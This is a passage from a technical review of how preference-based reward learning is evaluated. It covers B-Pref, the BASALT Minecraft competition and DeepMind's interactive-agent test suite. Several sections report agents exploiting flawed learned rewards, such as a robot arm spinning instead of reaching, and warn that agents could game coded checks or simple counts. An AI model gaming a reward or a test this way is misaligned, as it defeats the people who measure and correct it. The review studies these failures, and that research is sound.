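Lee and colleagues did not compare their simulated teachers with people. Metcalf and colleagues at Apple did so for the error-free teacher, using Walker with the goals of standing, walking and running. In each of ten rounds, fifty people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The reward model trained on 100 of these pairs per round. Other agents learned from the simulated teacher, which always picked the clip with the higher true return. The scores below are relative to those of an agent trained on the true reward, and are averaged over each stage of training.

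| Training stage | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Until the last round of questions | people | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | simulated teacher | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | people | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | simulated teacher | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The scores stayed close while new labels were still coming in. After the last round of labels, the agents trained on simulated labels scored higher, with the largest gap at standing.

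In the first round, people and the simulated teacher judged the same clips, and agents trained briefly on the human labels scored higher on all three tasks (0.87 against 0.69 for walking, for example). The human and simulated labels matched on only 58% to 75% of the pairs. Metcalf and colleagues think ties explain the higher scores. People often declared a tie between two clips of aimless movement, while the simulated teacher never did. This fits B-Pref's result on Quadruped, where a teacher that could declare ties was more useful than one that always chose.

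Metcalf and colleagues explain the later gap by saying that people are less able to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. Their data are also consistent with the labellers sharing an idea of good standing that differed from the programmed one. The labellers agreed with each other more as training went on, with Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for complete agreement) rising from about 0.1 to 0.45. By the eighth round, they agreed most about standing, the task on which their labels matched the program's least over the course of training. Because the programmed reward both produced the simulated labels and scored all the agents, any difference between the labellers' standard and the programmed one would count against the human labels.

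Watching the agents reveals a problem that their scores don't show. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that the agent people had taught to walk, which scored 0.80 for walking, was actually running, with both feet off the ground at once. It was hard to tell whether the agent people had taught to run ever left the ground. A programmed reward can also fail to measure what people like about a movement, such as the elegance that OpenAI's researchers saw in the backflip learned from comparisons.

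The study supports using simulated teachers for early development, as Metcalf and colleagues conclude, but it doesn't test B-Pref's main use, which is ranking algorithms. The experiment had only one algorithm, so it can't show whether PEBBLE would still beat PrefPPO with human labels. It also can't show whether the teachers that make errors resemble people more closely than the Oracle does, because it didn't include them.

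### What people look for in a clip

All of B-Pref's teachers add up the rewards inside a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. They propose a formula based on regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. When actions have predictable results, it is

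$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (\text{reward in the clip} + V_{\text{end}})$$

where $V$ is the total reward that a perfect player could still collect from that point on.

In a game where the player loses 1 point per step until reaching a goal, a player five steps away has a starting value of −5. In one clip, the player takes two steps towards the goal, losing 2 points and ending three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another, the player takes two steps away from the goal, also losing 2 points but ending seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A teacher that adds up rewards gives both clips the same score, so it chooses at random or calls a tie. Under the regret formula, a person has a 98% chance of picking the clip that moves towards the goal.

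To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van has to reach its destination, including the values of coins, roadblocks and different roads. They then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had passed a comprehension check. The regret formula fit these preferences better than the summed-reward formula, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.69. Neither formula fit them well, since the typical probability given to a person's actual answer was about 57% for regret and 54% for summed reward.

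Both formulas produced near-optimal agents with the larger training sets, but the regret formula succeeded more often with smaller ones. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of clips specifically to improve the summed-reward formula's results. Without that batch, its agents did worse than random ones. The difference between the formulas may be smaller in B-Pref's tasks, where the reward tracks progress as it happens and a clip's summed reward already reflects much of where the agent is heading.

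Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change people's answers to fit the formula instead. In one experiment, they showed each clip's summed reward or regret next to the video, without telling participants to use it. The answers moved towards the formula based on the quantity shown. Showing these values is impractical outside an experiment because it requires knowing the true reward. In another experiment, they trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, which also shifted their answers. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others.

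The training carried over poorly to a new game with different rewards. People who had learned to add up rewards still did so more than an untrained group, but training in regret made no significant difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game exhausted people. The untrained group's answers also already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

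If a label beside the video changes which clip people choose, a simulated teacher can be realistic only for particular instructions and a particular interface. Researchers who validate a simulated teacher against human answers would need to specify both.

### Failures that standard checks miss

Even when the true reward is exactly what people want, a high return shows only that one agent does well in the environment where it trained. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that B-Pref doesn't examine how a learned reward holds up when the environment's physics or starting positions change. B-Pref also doesn't train a new agent on the finished reward model. McKinney and colleagues ran that test and found that the reward model learned alongside a better agent could be worse.

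A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows how a benchmark can miss an important difference in design. They built a grid world in which a wall with a narrow gap separates two rooms, and the agent earns rewards for staying in one of them. They trained some agents on a single reward model and others on the average of five. The original agents did about equally well, so comparing their returns would have shown no benefit from using five models. The difference appeared when new agents were trained on the same reward models. All the new agents trained with five models did at least as well as the original, whereas with a single model some did much better and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

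The original agents had spent most of their time in the rewarding room, so the clips contained little information about the other one. A single network sometimes predicted high rewards in that other room by mistake, and new agents pursued them. Averaging five networks reduced these errors. The results come from a simple environment with simulated labels. In another small grid world, longer training did not harm new agents, although it had in Half-Cheetah, so the size of the problem varies between tasks.

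In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied a failure that shows up in the true return but not in the reward model's test accuracy. They trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons per task and tested them on comparisons from separate recordings. They then trained agents on the learned rewards and, for comparison, on the true rewards.

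| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching for a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. High speed happened to correlate weakly with high reward in the training clips, and no clip showed the arm spinning that fast. In the feeding task, almost every clip showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face, so the reward model learned to favour a lower value of the spoon's position relative to the mouth instead of a smaller distance. Both measures decrease until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the agent earned more predicted reward by moving it on towards the back of the head.

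Weak training of the agents can't explain these failures, because the learned rewards were higher for the bad behaviour than for the good. In the feeding task, the failing agent earned a predicted return of 277, while the agent trained on the true reward earned 124. More data of the same kind may not have helped much. Exactly 52,326 pairs can be formed from 324 recordings, so the clips were probably far less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. The averages come from three runs per task, but the differences are probably too large to be due to chance.

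Tien and colleagues also used several of B-Pref's error settings. Errors in the labels made the agents perform much worse, even though the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. With the Stochastic and Skip settings, the reward models were at least as accurate as with perfect labels. A developer who chose between reward models by test accuracy could easily have picked the wrong one.

In the main experiments, all the comparisons came from recordings made before the agent started training, so no teacher could mark down the spinning arm when it appeared, whereas B-Pref's teachers probably would have marked it down.

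## BASALT: Minecraft tasks scored only by people

B-Pref covers only goals already written as a formula. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed tests for goals that have no formula. It described four tasks in English, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, for agents to do in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks. People watch videos of the agents and decide which did the task better. Teams competed on these tasks in 2021 and 2022. They could build their agents any way they liked, so only some entries were trained on human preferences.

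### The case against hidden rewards

Shah and colleagues object that in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, an agent can learn the goal from the environment alone. They cite an experiment in which Kostrikov and colleagues (2018) gave Hopper the same reward at every step, whatever it did. It scored 1,000 points, about a third of an expert's score. This is another case of the early-ending leak, and the score is high because the standard scoring includes a point for every step the robot stays up. Agents trained only on curiosity, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, also tend to score highly in Atari games, because a wrong move often sends the player back to the familiar start.

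Shah adds two objections in his Alignment Newsletter. Some of these games allow only a few sensible goals (in Pong, a player either hits the ball back or loses the point), so they are a poor test of whether an agent can work out which goal people have in mind. Researchers also tune their methods' settings using the true reward, which the methods are supposed to do without.

Not all of this applies to a careful study. Christiano and colleagues had already removed the leak from early endings in their robot tasks. Researchers can also train an agent on a constant reward and publish its score as the zero point. The claim about few goals applies more to Pong than to the robots, since Hopper can learn to do backflips as well as run. The curiosity problem is harder to remove from Atari games, because hiding the end of a game from the agent doesn't stop the game from sending it back to the start.

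The objection about tuning applies to careful studies too. Suppose a researcher tries twenty combinations of settings and reports the one with the best true score. Even if all twenty are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be almost two standard deviations above the mean. A developer with a real task and no true reward can't choose settings this way and should expect a worse result. Lee and colleagues tuned on every task for B-Pref. Tuning on some tasks and reporting scores on others would reduce the problem, but the researcher would still need a true reward for the tasks used for tuning.

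Shah and his co-organisers therefore wanted tasks that no program could score. He argues that a team could use any such program as a reward function, and the tasks would then no longer test whether an agent can learn without one.

### The tasks and the matches

| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---:|
| FindCave | explore until it is inside a cave, without digging down from the surface | 3 minutes |
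| MakeWaterfall | build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | build a pen with a gate next to a village house and enclose at least two animals of one kind | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | build a house in the style of the village, then show it from all sides | 12 minutes |

In the two village tasks, the agent must not harm the village. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it ends the episode counts as its picture. Teams were not allowed to extract hidden information from the game, such as whether the agent was inside a village, because nobody could look up such facts in the real world.

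*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for 2022. The organisers ran every agent in the same set of Minecraft worlds and recorded the runs. In each match, a rater watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world. The rater answered factual questions about each video, such as whether the agent had created a waterfall, and then compared the agents on points such as the choice of location. Finally, the rater chose the better agent or declared a draw, and gave a reason of at least 100 characters.

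The organisers also retrained the finalists' agents from the submitted code, with up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback. This standardised almost everything in the evaluation except the raters' preferences. Shah and colleagues expected a second round of judging to give similar but not identical scores. They didn't consider rater bias a major problem for a competition, since teams were supposed to aim for whatever the raters preferred. They note that in a real application, someone would have to check that the raters' judgements match what is actually valuable.

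### How TrueSkill turns choices into scores

TrueSkill, a rating system from Microsoft, stores two numbers for each agent: a mean $\mu$, which is the current estimate of its skill, and an uncertainty $\sigma$. When agent A beats agent B, and leaving draws aside, the means change as follows:

$$\mu_A \leftarrow \mu_A + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_B \leftarrow \mu_B - \frac{\sigma_B^2}{c}\,v$$

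$$c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{c}, \qquad v = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

The constant $\beta$ represents how much an agent's performance varies from one match to the next. $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $t$, and $\Phi(t)$ is the area under the curve to the left of $t$. Their ratio $v$ measures how surprising the result is. It is 0.80 if the two means were equal, 0.29 if A was the favourite by one unit of $c$, and 1.53 if A was the underdog by the same amount. The winner's uncertainty shrinks too:

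$$\sigma_A^2 \leftarrow \sigma_A^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_A^2}{c^2}\,v\,(v+t)\right)$$

The loser's uncertainty shrinks by the same rule, with $\sigma_B$ in place of $\sigma_A$.

With the usual settings, a new agent starts with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3, and $\beta$ is 4.2. Suppose it beats an established agent that also has a mean of 25 but an uncertainty of only 1. The new agent's mean rises to 30.4 and its uncertainty falls to 6.3, while the established agent's mean falls to 24.9. The new agent's mean changes more because its rating was less certain. In the Elo system, by contrast, the loser gives up as many points as the winner gains.

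The organisers picked the pairs for each match to reduce the uncertainty as fast as possible. They then put the four tasks on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu - m}{\max(s, 1)}$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' $\mu$ values on a task. The lower limit of 1 prevents tiny differences between agents from becoming large differences in score. An agent's final score is its average over the four tasks.

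This makes every score relative to the pool. If three agents have means of 20, 25 and 30, the middle one scores 0. If a fourth agent with a mean of 45 is added, the middle one's score drops to −0.53, even though the agent hasn't changed. The winner scored 0.67 in 2021 and 0.73 in 2022, but we can't tell from these scores whether the winners improved. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the report on the first competition, warns against comparing scores across years for this reason.

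### The 2022 results

After the second competition, the organisers published the raters' answers and almost 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *BEDD* that 65 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers made 3,049 valid comparisons in 273 hours, or about five minutes each. The judging cost $14,849, roughly $870 for each of the 17 agents, whereas the original proposal had estimated about $100 per submission.

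| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

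The organisers supplied the imitation baseline, which learned to copy human players' actions. It started from VPT, an OpenAI model that had already learned to play Minecraft from online videos. The two humans were experts from the organising team and finished far ahead of every program on every task. GoUp led UniTeam mostly because it scored higher on the waterfall and house tasks, though UniTeam was better at finding caves.

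Two teams each trained a reward model on comparisons between videos. KAIROS combined this with imitation and scored −0.36. KABasalt spent much of its effort making VPT work with existing reinforcement learning software and scored −0.38. Both finished just below the imitation baseline. Differences this small are probably noise, and two entries built in a few months are a weak test of preference training.

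NotYourRL, a team in the 2021 competition, ran short of time and labelled clips with a program instead of asking people. The program always preferred human clips to the agent's, the agent's clips to random behaviour, and later clips to earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent. The team therefore submitted a version that had learned only by imitation. A network can probably distinguish a human player from a clumsy agent without learning what a good waterfall looks like. The team thought human feedback would have helped.

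### What the detailed questions add

The overall choice ranks the agents but doesn't show what they did badly. In the waterfall task, GoUp's agent made waterfalls at nearly the human rate, but it did worse than the humans on all the other questions, including the location and the quality of the picture. A program that checked only whether a waterfall existed would have missed most of the gap between GoUp and a person.

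In the cave task, raters thought that GoUp's agent searched sensibly and moved towards places likely to have caves, but it still struggled to find them. Milani and colleagues infer that its cave detector was the weak part. A team could use that inference to decide what to fix, which it could not do from a score of 0.31 alone.

For these findings, Milani and colleagues compared the answers for six agents, using only the 394 matches those agents played against each other, a fairly small part of the data. Each agent appeared about 33 times on each task, which is enough to distinguish people from programs but not two similar programs from each other.

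Researchers can also use the detailed answers to check the raters. Milani and colleagues recommend looking at the random agent, which ought to do badly on every question except the one about harming the village, since an agent that wanders aimlessly rarely destroys anything. If raters praised its choice of building site, there would be a problem with the raters or the question. The random agent came last in the overall scores on all four tasks.

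### How far to trust the raters

Mechanical Turk pays people for small online jobs, and some of them answer carelessly to save time. The organisers accepted only workers with more than 10,000 completed jobs and an approval rate above 99%, gave them a quiz on Minecraft, and required written reasons for their answers. They still threw out 417 answers (12%) because the reasons were duplicated or irrelevant. The organisers recommend that future competitions also require reasons, which are an easy way to detect carelessness. This check doesn't measure how often two careful raters would agree about the same pair of videos.

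Raters often found it hard to choose between two agents. In 2022, they declared a draw in 28% of the cave matches and 44% of the animal pen matches, compared with 80% in 2021. The drop may be because agents that start from VPT can at least find their way around, which gives raters more to compare. Milani and colleagues note that the switch from hired contractors to Mechanical Turk workers may also explain it.

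When agents are similar, the ranking is unstable. The top three teams of 2021 scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. TrueSkill's uncertainty for a single agent on a single task was typically about 0.7, so if the errors on the four tasks are independent, the uncertainty of an average score is up to

$$\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{4}} = 0.35$$

That is about three times the gap between first and third place, and Shah and colleagues say that a second evaluation could plausibly have ranked the top three differently. The agents' scores also varied between tasks, which the average does not show. KAIROS, that year's winner, scored 2.81 on the waterfall task and close to zero on all the others.

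The 2021 competition also had a public leaderboard, based on matches judged by participants and volunteers. Its ranking was completely different from the final one, which Shah and colleagues blame on the small number of comparisons. They recommend either making such a leaderboard accurate or removing it. Without an accurate leaderboard, teams had no reliable way to tell whether a change had improved their agent. Shah and colleagues list this among the likely reasons why fewer people took part than in a related Minecraft competition with a programmed score. Researchers can't tune their agents to a reward function that doesn't exist, but its absence also makes debugging much harder.

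The raters' written reasons were a poor measure of quality. Milani and colleagues used software to sort them into positive, neutral and negative. In matches involving the random agent, 63% of the reasons were labelled positive, compared with 74% for GoUp and 92% for each of the humans. They suggest that raters were kind because they knew the players were competing. Another likely cause is that each reason describes two players. One rater wrote that the left player had met all the requirements while the right one "did nothing and still behaved like a bot", and the software gives the whole sentence a single label. The tone of the comments did not differ significantly between the random agent and UniTeam, although the raters' choices ranked them far apart.

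### Winning with scripts

Shah and colleagues had hoped that scoring four different tasks together would favour general methods over hand-written solutions. But GoUp, the 2022 winner, used a good deal of hand-written code. Its members noticed that every task involves walking around, finding a target and then doing the job. They labelled thousands of images by hand to train detectors for caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and used a version of VPT for walking. A program switched between the parts, and scripts placed the pillars, walls and doors of the house. KAIROS, the 2021 winner, similarly trained a network on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise what was on the screen, and human designers supplied much of the remaining behaviour.

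Neither team broke the rules. The organisers allowed any method because real developers may use whatever works, and GoUp's detectors did learn from human labels. The results are sound evidence about which agents did the tasks better, but much weaker evidence about methods of learning from feedback, because a team's score also reflects how much knowledge of Minecraft it wrote into its program. B-Pref is better for comparing those methods, since it gives two algorithms the same task and the same answers, and hand-written scripts cannot affect the result.

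To reward research as well as results, the organisers of the 2022 competition asked each of five advisors to award a separate prize. The advisors read a description of each method, watched a video of the agent and could look at the score if they wished. UniTeam and KABasalt received two votes each, KAIROS one and GoUp none. This informal evaluation of the methods can't show which agent was better, but the advisors did recognise the two teams that had tried preference training, both of which the ranking had put below the baseline.

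The team KAIROS came first in 2021 with a largely engineered agent and ninth in 2022 with one that learned from comparisons. The other teams and the starting model also changed, so the drop doesn't show how much the method mattered. But it suggests that a team that wanted to win had little reason to work on learning from feedback. Milani and colleagues recommend giving future participants a wider range of example solutions, so that more of them start from the kind of method the competition is meant to promote.

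### Reusing the judgements

BEDD turned the competition into a lasting benchmark. Researchers with a new agent can record it in the published test worlds and have people compare it with the stored videos of the 17 earlier agents, instead of paying for the whole evaluation again. The rules forbid changes to the environments and allow the agent to see only the screen. Milani and colleagues explain that researchers had claimed to solve another Minecraft task, finding a diamond, after giving the agent extra information or simplifying the game.

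Small changes of this kind can matter a great deal. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared several implementations of Hopper and found that conclusions about learning algorithms did not carry over from one implementation to another. Fixed test worlds are also risky, because a researcher who knows them can keep adjusting an agent until it does well in them. Milani and colleagues warn that researchers may fit their methods too closely to these few tasks and mistake the result for progress.

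BEDD also suggests some easily measured signs of progress. People who built a house clicked the right mouse button about 180 times on average, mostly to place blocks, so an agent that never clicks it is probably not building anything. An agent that clicks often isn't necessarily building, however, and Milani and colleagues advise against training an agent on such counts because it could easily exploit them.

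Their more ambitious proposal is to train a model on the 3,049 comparisons to predict which of two agents a person would prefer. Developers would use it for quick feedback, and people would still make the final judgement. This partly reverses the original design, since Shah had ruled out automatic scoring because a team could turn it into a reward. The proposed model would be a reward model, and agents could exploit it like any other.

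Predicting the published choices would be a fairly easy test for such a model. Many of those matches pair a person with a program, or a working agent with the random one, and a model could predict the winner from how smoothly the player moves. Its predictions would also need to match new human choices between good agents it has never seen, including agents that developers had improved with the model's help.

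## DeepMind's interactive agents: scripted tests, rated recordings and live interaction compared

BASALT deliberately used no automatic scores, so its results can't show how often such scores would have agreed with human judgments. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team used both to evaluate one family of agents, which carry out typed requests in a simulated house. Between 2020 and 2022, the team compared two automatic measures, human ratings of recordings, and live sessions with people.

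### Following requests in a simulated house

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version. Two players, a setter and a solver, share a set of rooms full of toys and furniture. The setter types a request, such as "take the white robot and place it on the bed", or asks a question about the room. The solver carries out the request or types an answer. DeepMind recorded 610,608 episodes between pairs of people, in which setters typed 320,144 different messages, too many for anyone to write a separate success check for each.

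The agents first learned by imitating human solvers, including their clumsiness and lapses of attention. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), the team therefore added a reward model. Raters watched one recording at a time and marked the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake, placing 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes. They weren't asked to compare two clips, because conversations about different requests in differently furnished rooms are hard to compare.

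If the marks between two moments are all positive, training treats the later moment as preferred. The reward model outputs $U_t$, an estimate of how well the episode has gone up to time $t$. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model as before, but with the difference in $U$ between the two moments in place of the difference between two clips' returns. The agent's reward at each step is the change in the estimate, $r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$, so the rewards in an episode add up to the final estimate minus the initial one. An agent that keeps picking up the right object and dropping it again therefore gains nothing, provided that the estimate falls back each time.

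During reinforcement learning, a program recreated the room from a recorded episode and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The agent also continued to train by imitation.

### Four ways to score the agents

Prediction loss measures how well an agent predicts human actions in recordings it didn't train on. It is the easiest measure to obtain, and a computer can calculate it throughout training. But it gives every action equal weight, and people in the house do nothing at most time steps. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a maze with one junction. The turn at the junction decides whether the agent reaches the goal, but it hardly affects the average loss.

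In 2020, some agents were trained by imitation alone, while others were also trained on a reward for behaving like a human player. The extra training made agents worse at predicting human actions, but raters judged them successful in 47% of episodes, compared with 37% for similar agents without it.

Six scripted probe tasks test whether the agent can go to an object, lift it, place it next to another, name its colour, count objects, and say whether something is in the room. A program writes each request and checks the result, so the tests run automatically. They show which skills are weak, but they take a lot of work to write. For the lifting task, someone has to decide how high an object must be raised and whether that height should depend on the object. People who tried the tasks without feedback scored well but not perfectly, partly because their idea of a finished task differed from the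 program's criteria.

For its rated recordings in 2020, DeepMind replayed a human setter's side of an episode, let the agent respond, and had human raters skim the video and mark success or failure. It collected roughly 10,000 rated episodes per agent. On episodes with human solvers, individual raters agreed with the majority 88% of the time. This figure is inflated because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Three raters answering at random would agree with their majority 75% of the time.

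Live sessions are closest to the agents' intended use, but they are also the slowest and hardest to repeat. By 2022, DeepMind was running about 2,200 five-minute sessions per agent, or more than 180 hours of play. Every setter asks for different things. Setters also tend to give somewhat easier requests to less competent agents, which probably makes the gap between weak and strong agents look smaller than it is.

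In 2020, the best agent succeeded in 57.0% of recorded episodes and 59.0% of live ones. Raters judged both from video afterwards, so the comparison shows the effect of having a live setter but not whether taking part changes a person's verdict. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* suggests that a live setter can step out of the agent's way. The recorded test left out requests to hand something to the setter or to do two things in a row, because a replayed setter can't cooperate. The two success rates are therefore known to be close only for requests that don't need the setter's cooperation.

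### The Standardised Test Suite

The Standardised Test Suite, which DeepMind introduced in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, uses rated recordings of a fixed set of situations.

1. Researchers choose moments from real interactions. The original suite had ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, from a month of recordings between people that the agents hadn't trained on. The researchers included easy and hard scenarios in every category.
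2. A program restores the room and replays the lead-up. The agent receives the original images and text but has no control, and its body repeats what the human solver did.
3. At a chosen point, such as just after the request, the agent takes over for a fixed time. It does this ten times per scenario, which makes 1,600 recordings.
4. Raters watch each recording and mark the first moment of success or failure. If the agent fails before it succeeds, the recording counts as a failure.
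5. The agent's score is the percentage of successes, and the researchers rank the agents by this score.

In one scenario, the setter asks the solver to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. One agent did so. Another picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. The video of this mistake, unlike the score, suggests that the agent had understood some of the words but not how they fit together.

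The suite took less than a sixth of the human time that live sessions needed. DeepMind could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer raters. When the team tested raters on episodes with known answers, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) was close to 90%. The team concludes that rating errors add little variance, but they also distort the scores. If raters mark a share $a$ of real successes as successes and a share $b$ of real failures as successes, an agent with a true success rate of $p$ scores

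$$b + (a - b)\,p$$

A balanced accuracy of 90% means that $a - b$ is 0.8, so a real gap of ten points between two agents shows up as eight. The ranking stays the same as long as raters make errors at the same rates for every agent.

Comparisons with people are less reliable. DeepMind's agents roughly matched the average human player, who scored about 73%. The team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. In 25 of them the player hadn't tried, and in 34 the player was imprecise, ran out of time or had trouble with the controls. In the other 41, the rater had made a mistake or been very strict, or the answer was ambiguous. If all 41 deserved a pass, the human average would be about 84%. Expert players scored close to 100%, so matching the average player was a fairly low standard.

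### How well the cheaper measures predict live results

To compare the measures, DeepMind ranked the same agents by each one and calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the live results. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Method | What it measures | Human time per agent | Repeatability | Correlation with live sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
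| Prediction loss | match with recorded human actions | none | very high | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks | six coded skills | none once written | high | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | rated success in fixed scenarios | less than a sixth of live sessions | same scenarios, fallible raters | 0.81 |
| Live sessions | success at whatever people ask for | about 2,200 five-minute sessions | low | – |

The order makes sense because each test down the table is closer to a real interaction. The exact numbers are uncertain, however, because the published p-values correspond to only about 19 agents. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.56 to 0.92 for the suite and 0.26 to 0.85 for the scripted tasks. The suite is probably the better guide, but its lead could be much smaller than it looks.

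The correlations also combine two tasks, identifying bad agents and ranking good ones. Both automatic measures identified bad agents well. Among good agents, however, prediction losses clustered near the best achievable value, and the scripted scores became too noisy to trust. A developer choosing between two promising versions needs a measure that can distinguish good agents from each other.

Heavy use could also make the suite less reliable. DeepMind evaluated more than 500 agents on it and raised the score by 24%. As with BASALT's fixed test worlds, some of that gain may be specific to the 160 scenarios. The team says it must keep checking whether the suite's scores still match results from live interaction. The highest-scoring agent was too large to run in real time, so the team could not check its score that way.

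### Preference training and the scripted rewards

In the 2022 experiments, the agent trained by both imitation and preferences succeeded in 89% of live interactions. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports this as 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another, which implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent trained by imitation alone did significantly worse, and it was slower when it did succeed.

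The preference-trained agent also did better on the other measures. On the scripted task of placing one object next to another, more imitation training had stopped helping, but adding preference training roughly doubled the success rate. The preference-trained agent, with 71 million parameters, also beat an imitation-only agent with 165 million, both on the scripted tasks and on a new test suite of 162 scenarios. The improvement was larger for moving things than for answering questions. This agreement between measures is fairly strong evidence that preference training helped, because the agent hadn't trained on any of these scores.

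DeepMind also trained agents directly on the programmed rewards of the six scripted tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on the 162 scenarios, which came from sessions where setters had tried to challenge the agent. One setter asked for a triangle made of three books, and another asked where to find the ball that isn't used for tennis. The team presumes that the agents couldn't handle such varied requests. Another possible cause is that the agents had learned to exploit details of the coded checks. Watching them do the scripted tasks would help show which explanation is right.

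The correlation of 0.64 that made scripted scores look like a reasonable guide came from agents that had learned from people. In such agents, a better score on lifting or counting usually went with better skills in general. Training on the six tasks broke this connection, and nobody could have detected this from the scripted scores alone. A high scripted score is therefore much better evidence if the developers kept the tasks out of training.

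A coded check can be enough when it captures nearly the whole goal. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent for the video game Bleeding Edge to head for one of three launch pads. A simulated teacher preferred recordings in which the agent reached that pad, then those in which it reached another pad, and ranked faster runs above slower ones. Counting which pads the agent reaches measures most of what the teacher rewarded. Jelley, Cao and colleagues also point out that game designers may want a character to play in a certain style, which the count does not measure.

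### Where the suite and live sessions part ways

DeepMind also trained agents with instructions from a network that imitated human setters, instead of replayed recordings of those setters. In live sessions and on the original scenarios, these agents did as well as those trained with replays, but they did worse on the 162 harder scenarios. This difference showed up in the suite but not in live testing, probably because few live setters asked for anything so difficult. The suite also uses replays, but if that had favoured the agents trained with replays, they should have done better on the original scenarios too.

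If an agent's score rises from 40% to 60% and then stops, it may have mastered the easy scenarios and have only very hard ones left. DeepMind addresses this by adding scenarios in numbered versions and continuing to report scores on the old ones. Scores on different versions can't be compared with each other. The newer set includes a request to eat two fruits, which is probably impossible for a character that can only move, handle objects and type, so a perfect score may be out of reach.

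The suite also can't test cooperation. Once the agent takes over, the setter stands still and says nothing. An agent that asks which of two balls the setter means gets no reply, although DeepMind instructed raters of the training data to reward such relevant questions. In several of the 162 scenarios, the agent has to hand something to the setter, who can't take it. The replayed lead-up shows only what a human solver did, so the agent never has to recover from a mistake it made earlier in the conversation.

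Marking only success or failure leaves out how the agent behaved. An agent that wanders and knocks things over before placing the cup correctly may get the same mark as one that goes straight to it. DeepMind recovers some of this information from the time of the success marker and from how often an agent succeeds in ten attempts at one scenario. BASALT's paired videos and detailed questions capture more, but they take raters longer. Guessing can also raise a success rate. An agent that couldn't see did reasonably well on the suite's questions, many of which have only a few possible answers, but it failed nearly all the requests for action.

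Other researchers can't easily repeat the test, because DeepMind didn't release the environment, the data or the rating tools. The method also needs an environment that can be restored to an exact earlier state, which rules out most real robots.

DeepMind hoped to replace the raters with a trained network, and had tried this in 2020 for requests that involved action. The network was trained only on ratings of human players. Its balanced accuracy was 82% on human episodes but 62% on the best agent's, compared with 50% for guessing. Its estimated success rates still tracked the human ratings closely across many agents ($R^2 = 0.92$), since errors on single episodes can largely cancel out in an average. Those agents ranged from nearly random to fairly skilled, so the result doesn't show that the network could tell two good agents apart.

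### Blind choices in a building game

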